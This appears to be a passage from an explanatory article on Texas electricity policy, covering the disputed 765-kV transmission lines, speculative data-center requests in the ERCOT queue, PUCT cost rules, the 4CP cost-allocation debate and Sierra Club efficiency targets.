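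The Texas Public Policy Foundation wants to pause the 765-kV transmission lines. Texas Scorecard's *Study Raises Alarm Over Bureaucratic Overreach in 765-kV Transmission Lines* reports that critics compare bringing power to the energy-rich Permian Basin to "hauling water to the ocean." Bennett and Piracci ask whether cheaper alternatives exist. The cost argument is stronger than the comparison, because the basin's gas can't power a data center until someone builds a plant to burn it.

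Part of the energy industry also wants stricter screening. Matthew Boms, who directs the Texas Advanced Energy Business Alliance, told Cobler that many requests come from speculators and that joining the queue requires little more than filling out a form. Serious developers benefit when weaker projects leave the queue, but they also benefit from the softer deposit rules.

Regulators have tried to satisfy both sides. A statement on Batch Zero in San Saba News' *PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers* promised to put reliability and "the concerns of Texas ratepayers first." In June, Governor Abbott told the PUCT to make data centers pay in full for the electric infrastructure they need, Masum reports. The July proposal would have done much of that, but the September rules gave up money that could have reduced other customers' bills.

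Some power sellers side with households on how to divide transmission costs. NRG, a large power company, warned the PUCT that planned lines could more than double annual transmission costs, and that keeping 4CP would shift more of those costs to residential customers. Factories and cryptocurrency mines that now shut down at the summer peaks would lose the most from replacing 4CP.

The Sierra Club wants Texas utilities to reduce demand by expanding their energy-saving programs from about 0.2 percent of load to 1 percent by 2030. That would free up only a small fraction of the power data centers have requested, but it would lower bills whether or not the data centers are built.
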